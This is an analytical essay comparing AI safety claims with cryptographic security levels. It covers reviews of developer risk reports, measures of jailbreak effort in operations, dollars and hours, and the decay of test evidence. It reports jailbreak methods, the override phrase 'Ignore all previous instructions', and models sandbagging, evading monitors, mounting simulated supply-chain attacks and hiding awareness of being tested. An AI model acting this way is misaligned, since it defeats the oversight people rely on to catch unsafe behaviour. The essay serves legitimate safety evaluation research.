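Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment of the claim in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

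The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

There is no contradiction in agreeing with a claim and rejecting the argument for it. How likely a claim is to be true depends on everything a person knows. How well a particular test supports the claim depends on whether the test would have come out differently if the claim were false. Suppose a reviewer is already 90% sure that a model is safe and learns that it has passed the developer's tests. If a safe model would pass 99% of the time and an unsafe one 95% of the time, the reviewer should now be

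(0.90 × 0.99) / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 90.4%

sure, which is hardly any change. If an unsafe model would pass only 10% of the time, the same result should raise the reviewer's confidence to about 99%. When METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, it was in effect saying that an unsafe model might well pass.

METR had made a similar judgement in May about a different risk, that a model might automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's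 report. It agreed because of its own testing of the model and because there were no public reports that the model had automated a key field.

Cryptographers treat weak evidence for an algorithm's security as a reason not to use it, even though it may turn out to be secure. AI developers release models on much less evidence, so a safety claim can easily be true without anyone having shown that it is.

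Outsiders also have trouble checking the evidence. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on extensive access to the company's private data. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Even people who saw all of that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could not say for certain whether they had, even with a defined threshold and privileged access.

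### Splitting a broad claim into narrow ones

Defenders of safety cases can reasonably reply that although "low risk" may be too vague to test, a developer can split it into smaller claims that are specific enough to test. Anthropic does this in its Risk Report, where eight numbered claims support the conclusion about misalignment. They include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's measures would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

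Because Anthropic had treated its models' abilities, their alignment, and its monitoring separately, METR could say which of these it found convincing. Narrow claims can also turn out to be plainly false. For example, an engineer can check a log to see whether a particular filter was running on particular traffic in March. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its filters and changed its rating for some chemical and biological risks as a result.

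Most of the eight claims are not of that sort, however. Their wording includes "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and small differences in how people read such phrases multiply when the claims are combined. Take the claims that pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that the company is somewhat likely to prevent the resulting catastrophe. A reader who takes these to mean 5% and 60% gets a risk of

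0.05 × 0.40 = 2%.

Another reader might choose 1% and 80%, which gives 0.2%. Both readings are reasonable, but the results differ by a factor of ten.

The evidence for a single claim may also overlap. Anthropic offers four arguments against pervasive hidden misalignment: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training these models received, and an assessment of their behaviour. It rates such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each argument alone, and "very unlikely" on all four combined. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and each argument alone would lower the probability of misalignment to 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. If the four are independent, the odds multiply to (3/7)⁴, a probability of about 3%. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, together they are no stronger than one, and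 the probability stays at 30%. One possible shared mistake, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would weaken the assessment of the current models and probably the record of earlier ones too.

Adding up the parts also requires a claim that nothing is missing. Anthropic states this as its seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has considered the ways a catastrophe could happen. A critic can refute it by describing a route that Anthropic overlooked, but no test can confirm it, and it is about as broad as the original claim. Cryptographers face the same difficulty with whole products, but for a single algorithm a conditional proof can cover every attack that the security definition allows, including those nobody has thought of. A safety case for an AI model has no comparable theorem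 connecting its parts to its conclusion.

Making the claims still narrower could make them less relevant to safety. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that one could define undesirable behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus", which is precise but has nothing to do with safety. FAR.AI's rule is far more sensible, but it too gains precision by leaving out accuracy and the user's abilities, which both affect how dangerous help is.

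Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, doubts that checking safety cases should be the priority yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses, look for evidence in many ways and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Splitting a claim into parts helps only if someone then collects good evidence on those parts. But her proposal is compatible with safety cases, since a list of specific claims gives investigators a starting point.

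### What would settle it

For misuse claims, a developer could commit in advance to a set of requests held by an outside body, a number of attempts, a rule for what counts as harmful help and a maximum success rate. Outside testers would then attack the model, and two panels of specialists would grade the replies without knowing which model had written them. If the panels agreed at least as well as FAR.AI's labellers did, and the developer accepted their verdict, the narrow claim would be refutable much as a cryptographic one is. A separate trial would have to measure how much a jailbroken model helps people, by comparing those who had one with those who did not. If models with worse scores in the first test did not help people more in the second, the narrow claim would be precise but not useful.

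Misalignment claims need a different experiment, because the missing figure is how often an unsafe model would pass the developer's tests. One team could train some models to have hidden harmful aims, mix them with ordinary models and ask a second team to tell them apart using the developer's usual methods. The share of models with planted aims that passed would be a rough estimate of that figure. The estimate would probably be too low, since planted aims may be easier to find than aims that arise by accident. If most of these models passed, the developer's tests would add little support to a rating of "low", which would have to rest on other grounds, such as limits on what the models could do.

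## Is there a common unit of attack effort?

A developer and a tester who agree on what counts as harmful help still have to measure how hard that help was to get. Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. A standards body can set a minimum work factor only if everyone measures it in the same unit, which for cryptographers is the basic operation. People who test AI safeguards have used operations, dollars, hours of expert work and attempts. A ratio within any one of these units is easy to convert into bits, because each doubling of effort is one bit and a hundredfold difference is about 6.6, but it is harder to convert one unit into another.

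### Counting operations

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, June 2026) comes closest to the cryptographers' unit. It counts the floating-point operations (the additions and multiplications that a graphics processor performs) that an attack uses. The paper argues against reporting only how often an attack succeeds within a set number of attempts, such as ten. By that measure, a model broken on the first attempt and a model broken on the tenth both score 100%, although the second took ten times as much work to break.

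A language model with *N* parameters does roughly 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens, so a 300-token reply from a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4.8 trillion. Ehghaghi and colleagues added up the operations for each attack, including those of any second model that helps the attacker and of the model that grades the replies. They ran each attack on 200 harmful requests for up to ten steps, stopping on each request once the attack succeeded. Their main measure, compute to 50% risk, is the average number of operations per request at the first step by which the attack has succeeded on at least half of the requests. If the attack doesn't reach half within ten steps, the measure is counted as infinite.

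The study compared three kinds of attack. One is a gradient-based search, which needs access to the model's parameters. Another uses a second model to rewrite the request, and the third uses a set of ready-made templates. The models tested included Tulu3-8B, whose developers released a version from each stage of its training, and Qwen2.5, which comes in several sizes. The amounts of compute below are in trillions of operations.

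| Model | Gradient-based | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B, before these stages | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu3-8B, after the first stage | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu3-8B, after the second stage | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu3-8B, after the last stage | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
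| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

Breaking the finished Tulu3-8B therefore takes 504, 72 or 26 trillion operations, depending on the attack. A cryptographer would rate the model by the lowest figure, about 2⁴⁴·⁵. A tester who had tried only the gradient-based attack would have rated it more than 4 bits too high. Even 504 trillion operations is tiny by cryptographic standards, since a processor that does 100 trillion a second would finish in about five seconds.

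Training did not make the model steadily safer either. The first stage raised the compute needed for the template attack from 9 to 52 trillion operations, but the next two lowered it to 26 trillion. The net gain was 1.5 bits, one bit less than after the first stage.

Making the model larger had a similarly small effect. When Qwen2.5 grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the operations needed for the least compute-intensive attack rose from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion, again about 1.5 bits. Some of that increase probably doesn't reflect resistance, because a larger model takes more operations to produce any reply, even if it refuses no more often. After ten steps, the template attack had worked on 99% of requests to the smallest model and 94% of requests to the largest. The larger model also uses about 14 times as many operations per token when serving ordinary users.

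Ehghaghi and colleagues chose operations as the unit because the count does not depend on the attacker's hardware. Anyone can convert it into energy, processor time or money with the right factor. The count also puts attacks that work in very different ways on one scale, which a standards body would need.

But bits are useful partly because half the work gives half the chance of breaking a cipher, so one number covers any amount of work. The scale lacks this property, because jailbreak success does not keep rising in proportion to the work. When Ehghaghi and colleagues searched for attacks on a small Qwen2.5 model and reused them on the larger Qwen3-8B, the success rate rose quickly and then levelled off at around 15%. More computation of the same kind would not have raised it to 50%, though an attacker who needs only one answer may be satisfied with 15%. The effort required also depends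 on the subject of the request. For one model with extra safety training, it differed about fivefold between harassment and cybercrime.

The absolute totals are doubtful as well. The grader has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens at a time, so by the paper's own formula each judgement should take around 32 trillion operations. That is more than several of the totals in the table, so the ratios are safer to use. The study covered only three attacks, none adapted to a particular defence, and no leading commercial model. The count also leaves out human thought, so the 26 trillion operations do not include the time it took to invent the templates.

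### What a jailbreak costs in dollars

FAR.AI's July 2026 tests used a unit that is easier to grasp. Timm and colleagues estimated what an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit would spend to find one universal jailbreak. The toolkit combines 67 known techniques, and each combination is a candidate. The estimate multiplies four quantities:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates.

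1. **Price per attempt.** This is the number of tokens in a typical exchange times the price the AI company charges for them.
2. **Attempts per candidate.** The imagined attacker first tries a candidate on 8 requests and drops it unless it works on at least half. A candidate that survives gets a full test on 103 requests, enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of recognising the stronger.
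3. **Candidates tried.** If one candidate in 200 would pass both tests, the attacker has to work through 200 on average.
4. **Near-duplicates.** Ten successful candidates may be small variations on one idea. An attacker who has not hit on that idea will miss all ten, so the formula raises the cost when the successful candidates share most of their techniques.

Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, a tenth of candidates survive the first test, one in 200 is universal, and the correction for near-duplicates is 1.5. Each candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts on average, so the cost is

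$0.02 × 17.5 × 200 × 1.5 = $105.

These inputs are invented, but the result is close to the $102 that Timm and colleagues estimated for Grok 4.5 in chemistry. For Claude Fable 5 in the same field, they found no universal jailbreak and reported a cost of more than $14,200. That is at least 139 times as much, or a difference of about 7 bits.

They also calculated the cost for a less careful attacker who skips the first test and runs every candidate on all 103 requests.

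| Field | Grok 4.5, with first test | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with first test | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

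Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out at over $14,200 in every field, under both assumptions.

The choice of attacker can change which side of a fixed threshold a safeguard falls on. FAR.AI calls a safeguard "weak" if it costs less than $500 to break and "moderate" if it costs $500 to $5,000. In chemistry, Grok 4.5 is weak against the careful attacker and moderate against the careless one, although its safeguards are the same. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives a third figure for Grok 4.5, $24 in the cyber field, calculated by dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found. The same tests therefore support prices of $24, $206 and $954, a spread of more than 5 bits.

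The ranking is much more stable. Timm and colleagues varied the size of the first test, the threshold for a universal jailbreak and several other settings, and Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to attack, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. That stability is enough for a buyer choosing between two models. A rule for retiring any safeguard that can be broken for less than a fixed price would also need an agreed formula, and the price would still depend on what AI companies charge. If a company halved its price per token, its model's measured security would fall by one bit.

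### What a thousand failures can show

The figure of $14,200 comes from the amount of testing. When no candidate succeeds, the formula divides by zero and the estimated cost is infinite. Timm and colleagues avoided this with the rule of three, a standard way of drawing a conclusion from an unbroken run of failures. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

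*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

After 1,000 attempts without a success, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. The price floor is calculated by assuming that the rate equals this limit. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 floor in biology as Claude Fable 5, although both were cheap to break in the other fields. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many candidates and all of them had failed, the floor would have risen to about $142,000 without any change in the models.

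If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the success rate could still be 0.3%. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so that rate would mean some 300,000 universal jailbreaks. To show by sampling that fewer than one candidate in 2⁴⁰ works, testers would need about 3.3 trillion failures in a row. At one cent per candidate, that would cost $33 billion, and 40 bits of security would still be far too little for a cipher.

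Cryptographers rated AES by arguing from its structure that the known shortcuts do not help much, not by guessing trillions of keys. A developer who wanted to claim 40 bits of security for a safeguard would need a similar argument about why attacks fail, and no one has such an argument for a language model.

The rule of three also assumes that the attacker picks candidates at random, which a skilled attacker would not do. FAR.AI had one experienced red-teamer choose 500 combinations by hand. For Grok 4.5, 385 of them (77%) were universal in at least one field, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 1.8% to 46%. Experience therefore reduced the attack effort by 3 to 5 bits on these two models. The red-teamer found nothing against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is better evidence that those models resist attack than the random search alone.

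Even so, the floor applies only to this toolkit. FAR.AI left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's replies because running them on so many candidates would have cost too much, though it acknowledges they can be particularly effective against well-defended models. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, announced an automated method of this kind that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a method might pay more or less than $14,200, and FAR.AI's tests cannot show which.

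Some developers measure attack effort in attempts rather than money. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model resists every one of a given number of jailbreak attempts. For planted instructions, it reports an average across individual attempts, of which the new model resisted 99.79%, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a gain of about 4 bits. If attempts were independent, an attacker would now need about 330 for an even chance of success.

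However, the attempts may not be independent. Twenty-one successes in 10,000 attempts could be 21 flukes, or they could all come from one prompt that works every time. In the second case, an attacker who has the prompt needs only one attempt. The average is the same in both cases, so OpenAI's stricter measure for jailbreaks is more useful.

### Hours of expert work

AISI measures how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. The specialists took 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to break the second's. That increase of about 40 times, or a little over 5 bits, is some of the best evidence that safeguards can improve quickly.

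The two times measure different kinds of work, though. The tester spent the 10 minutes looking up a publicly known attack and applying it to the first model. The 7 hours on the second model included inventing a new attack. If someone had published that attack the day before, the second model might have taken 10 minutes too.

Xander Davies of AISI used the same figures in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* and called attack time "a pretty rough metric". In the talk's other comparisons, attack time varied with the model and the type of request. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and 5 hours to jailbreak. A single model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so its developer could truthfully report either figure.

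The testers also had help that an outsider would not get. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers direct access to the scores from its filters, so they could see how close each attempt had come. Cryptographers also give the attacker extra help in their security games, but this help makes 7 hours a poor estimate of how long an outsider would take. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

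Hours of red-teaming do not add up the way computing operations do. A thousand machines can split a search for a key and finish in about a thousandth of the time. Ten red-teamers working for an hour might do better than one working for ten hours, because one of the ten happens to have the right idea, or might do worse, because none has time to follow an idea through. Better tools also shorten the work, so an attack that took 7 hours last year may take less time now.

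This summer, two tests of GPT-5.6, one reported in hours and the other in dollars, gave very different impressions of how hard the model was to break. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for the model states that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some of them within hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, 7 hours of expert time would cost $1,050, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's floor of $14,200 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The results do not contradict each other, because OpenAI says it dealt with the reported attacks before release, and AISI tested long tasks with software tools, whereas FAR.AI tested single conversations.

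Everything in these studies has a price, so dollars could serve as a common unit if people agreed on wages, processor costs and tools. Cryptographers have had to make similar choices, and their disagreements can be larger in bits, as with the estimates for HAWK-512 after the attack, which differ by 27 bits. But cryptographers can tolerate more error because a good cipher has dozens of bits to spare. In FAR.AI's chemistry tests, the weakest and strongest models had a measured difference of about 7 bits, and in the cyber field a change of formula changed the price for a single model by 5 bits.

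### Finding an attack and running it

A cipher's security level measures the work of running a known attack on a new key. It leaves out the cost of discovering the attack. Anthropic spent about $100,000 finding the attack on HAWK, which anyone can now read for free. A forger would still need an estimated 2⁸¹ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations to recover a single HAWK-512 key.

Dollars and expert hours mostly measure discovery. FAR.AI compares a universal jailbreak to a "reusable key" and says that its prices show how hard an attack is to find. Once someone has found it, using it on another request costs about as much as asking an ordinary question. If finding the jailbreak costs *F* and each use costs *R*, the average cost over *n* uses is

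*F* / *n* + *R*.

A jailbreak that cost $14,200 to find and 5 cents to use costs an average of $1.47 per use over 10,000 uses. For a cipher, *R*, the cost of each use, is the enormous part, and sharing the method does not reduce it.

A cipher makes an attacker do vastly more work than a legitimate user. Someone with a working jailbreak does about the same work as an honest customer, so by this measure the safeguard gives roughly zero bits of security against them. It may still give plenty of protection against everyone who does not have the jailbreak. But that protection depends on secrecy, and cryptographers try not to rely on an attacker's ignorance of the method.

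The operation counts fall in between. The gradient-based attack starts a new search for each request, so its 504 trillion operations have to be repeated each time, as in cryptography. The template attack reuses material that other people wrote, and its 26 trillion operations are mainly spent trying the templates out, which is one reason it appears to take so little effort.

Attackers can reuse jailbreaks only to a limited extent. Timm and colleagues generally adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because companies tend to block the exact wording of popular attacks. An attacker may therefore have to find a new jailbreak after each repair, although this could take less effort if the underlying idea still works. For a model that its developer hosts, the effort needed to find a jailbreak is therefore worth measuring. AISI points out that developers cannot repair copies of a model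 that people have already downloaded, so one jailbreak can keep working on those copies indefinitely.

In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks that scores obtaining a jailbreak separately from using it. "Discoverability" measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, and "ease of weaponization" measures how much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. Two other scores measure how much the jailbreak adds to the attacker's existing tools and how many different tasks it works on. The four scores add up to a severity level from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

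This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to repair first, but it does not give a unit of effort. Adding scores works like adding bits only if a point stands for the same multiple on every scale, and Anthropic does not set such a multiple. Its scores also depend on what else is available. In one of its examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The attacker's work is the same whenever the jailbreak happens, but Anthropic would rate it as severe just before the flaw became known and give it a severity of zero today, when any scanner can find the flaw.

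### Misalignment claims have no attacker to time

All these measures apply when somebody is trying to break the system. A misalignment claim involves no attacker, so there is no work factor to report. Testers instead count how often a model misbehaves.

OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra with more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on how its staff used its coding agent. The new model received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Halving the flag rate does not double an attacker's work the way an extra bit of security would. The rate depends on which tasks the company chose and what its monitoring could detect.

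A different set of tasks can give the opposite result. In September 2026 AISI reported that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both findings can be correct, because a model may behave better in everyday programming and worse in situations that give it a particular opportunity to misbehave. A cipher's security level avoids this problem because it already covers the worst situation an attacker can choose.

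AISI has also looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. It used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no case in which a model's written reasoning showed an intention to underperform. By the rule of three, this suggests a rate below about 0.11%. But the calculation assumes that the monitor would have caught every case. If it catches only a share *d* of them, the limit after *n* clean records is

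3 / (*n* × *d*).

If the monitor catches one case in ten, the limit rises to 1.1%. If it catches none, the search sets no limit, however many records it covers. AISI acknowledges that models might be sandbagging in ways its monitor cannot catch. In a few cases the models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently, so the records may not be a fair sample of ordinary behaviour.

OpenAI's own tests give a reason to worry about *d*. When told to evade its monitors, GPT-6 Astra could underperform without being detected and sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that, without such instructions, the model breaks safety rules more often than its predecessor. Still, a monitor that misses evasion the model was told to attempt would probably also miss some that it attempted unprompted. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that the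 absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

The rate of misbehaviour matters because people use these systems so much. If a model does something seriously harmful in one task in a million, a company that runs 10 million tasks a day should expect ten such events daily. The number of events grows with the volume of ordinary use rather than with an attacker's budget. A developer can lower the expected harm by restricting where it deploys the model, even if the model does not improve.

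Monitoring is a partial exception, because people can play the part of a misbehaving model. AISI has a team that attacks the internal monitors of AI companies, and the team could record how many hours it needs to get something past them. Those hours would provide a work factor for the claim that the monitors catch sabotage. But they would measure human effort, which a model with a hidden aim would not need. It could look for a way around the monitor during its normal work, using computing that the company was already paying for.

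## Can the decline of a claim be foreseen, and what should trigger its withdrawal?

The cost of the best known attack on an unchanged algorithm can only fall, slowly as computing gets cheaper and suddenly when someone finds a better method.

Standards bodies can plan for the slow decline. If the price of computing halves every two years, an attacker with a fixed budget gains half a bit a year. An algorithm that is 20 bits out of reach today would come within reach in about 40 years, and a standards body could set a retirement date well before then. Nobody can forecast new ideas, such as the attack on HAWK, in this way. The quantum threat to RSA falls in between because the idea is already known and only the engineering remains, so NIST could base its timetable on a rough forecast.

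Withdrawing an AI safety claim is harder to schedule than retiring a cryptographic algorithm, because the effort needed for an attack can rise as well as fall. The system, the harm it could do and the value of the test results also change.

### Updates and repairs

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI added safety results for two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its system card for GPT-6 Astra. Fifteen days later, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026) reported new safety results for an update to both models. The updated models kept their names, but nobody could assume that the September results still applied to them. OpenAI also warns that the scores it gives for older models may come from later versions and differ from those it published at launch. By contrast, banks today use the same AES algorithm that cryptographers were attacking in 2005, so results from those attacks still apply.

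Developers can also make a model harder to attack after someone has broken it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how an early version with its biological filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. After the repair, the model refused every such request. Versions with all their safeguards on had refused throughout, so the repair restored a second layer of protection. Repairing HAWK, by contrast, would have produced a different algorithm with its own security level.

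Some vulnerabilities take a long time to fix. From September 2022 to July 2024, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override a developer's instructions to OpenAI's leading models, according to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes an arms race in which developers block one attack at a time and leave similar ones open. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company reruns old jailbreaks against new models to check that its fixes last. These tests show whether the old attacks still work, but give little indication of how hard it is to find a new one.

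A new version of a model can also be less resistant to jailbreaks than the last. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quotes the company as saying that the two models' resistance to jailbreaks had worsened and that it then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Grok 4.5 resisted biology jailbreaks better than Grok 4.3, but Timm and colleagues found about as many universal jailbreaks as before, or more, in the other four fields. A single retirement date for all safety claims about Grok would therefore have been wrong for at least one field.

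### Better attackers

A model that its developer leaves alone does resemble a cipher, because attackers keep improving. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, using language models as the attackers. They removed the safeguards from 22 open models by training each on about 1,500 harmful examples, so that they would agree to take part. They then tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, using four methods that imitate human red-teamers. The attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, and only the best method counted for each pair.

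Panfilov and colleagues measured ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score. Against any one target, success followed an S-shaped curve. Attacks usually worked while the attacker was at least as capable as the target, and success dropped sharply once the target was ahead. If *s* is the share of requests on which the attack works, *x* the attacker's exam score and *y* the target's, the curve is

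logit(*s*) = *a* + *b* × [logit(*x*) − logit(*y*)],

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and *a* and *b* are fitted separately for each target.

If a target scores 60%, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1.5, an attacker that scores 40% succeeds on about 23% of requests. If someone then releases a model that scores 75% and an attacker removes its safeguards, the success rate rises to about 74%, although the target has not changed.

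This is the closest AI equivalent to the slow decline of a cipher. A developer could fit the curve for a deployed model, track the scores of new models that attackers can download, and estimate when the success rate will pass a limit. The estimate would be rough. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%, so predictions for much stronger attackers extend the curve beyond the data. Four early Llama models also resisted attacks much better than their scores would suggest. Panfilov and colleagues take this as evidence that heavy safety training can lengthen a system's useful life. Developers therefore cannot use one model's curve to predict when another will decline. The study also left out attacks that use a model's internals, and these attacks are usually more effective.

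Panfilov and colleagues forecast from this curve that human red-teamers, whose abilities are roughly fixed, will succeed less and less often against newer models. A developer could then truthfully report that its human testers had found nothing, even though an attacker with a newer AI model might still succeed.

### More harm from the same jailbreak

A jailbreak becomes more dangerous when the model can do more, even if finding it takes the same effort. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the level of hacking ability it calls "Critical". With suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reported in the same announcement that the model resisted jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor.

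If a new model cuts the number of successful attackers to a quarter but lets each do ten times as much damage, the expected harm is two and a half times as high. A standards body can set a minimum of 112 bits of security that applies whichever cipher people choose, but an AI developer has to raise the required level of protection as the model becomes more capable. A safeguard can therefore fall below the requirement without getting any weaker.

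### When a test stops being evidence

Test results can also lose their value when models recognise tests. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra, which had already shown many. OpenAI says an evaluation can be treated like a contaminated one, whose questions the model saw in training, if the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored.

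Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured how often GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 had done so in 27.7% at the very high setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw in GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence that the model was either aligned or misaligned.

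Discarding the samples in which a model mentions the test removes only the awareness it puts into words. Suppose a model completes 10,000 tests without misbehaving and mentions the test in 41.1% of them. By the rule of three, the remaining 5,890 still give an upper limit of about 0.05% on the rate of misbehavior, against 0.03% for the full set. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and about 57% fewer once OpenAI removed tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested. Stated awareness therefore does not explain the improvement.

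It is harder to allow for a model's awareness of being tested when the model doesn't state it. OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about what to write in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed them 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. A model with that much control could leave its suspicions of a test out of its reasoning. In January 2025, Williams-King and colleagues compared this problem to malicious software that looks for signs of an analyst's test machine, such as an unusually small hard drive, and does nothing harmful if it finds them.

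Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. During the simulated supply-chain attacks that AISI reported, GPT-6 Astra often considered whether the setting was real. AISI noted that if the model attacks only when it correctly concludes that the setting is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave outside a test. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he interprets similar scores from a newer model as a sign of losing ground. That interpretation is plausible, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

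AES gives the same output for the same key and message whether a bank or a tester runs it, but an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Old results about misalignment may therefore need to be withdrawn even if nobody has observed new misbehaviour.

### What outsiders can see

Withdrawing a claim depends on someone learning that it has failed. Cryptographers usually publish their attacks, and others can check them. People who find jailbreaks have good reason to be more careful, because a published prompt could help someone build a weapon before the developer blocks it. But in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that current secrecy goes well beyond what this risk justifies.

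In August 2026 they wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies' reward programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers flaws it has already fixed, and OpenAI's covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". It may be unclear whether researchers are free to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The developers grade the reports themselves, often by rules the researchers cannot see.

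Other companies generally exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that its model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Companies may stay silent because a written record of a known flaw could later help someone sue them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so neither author is a neutral observer, but others can check the programmes' terms.

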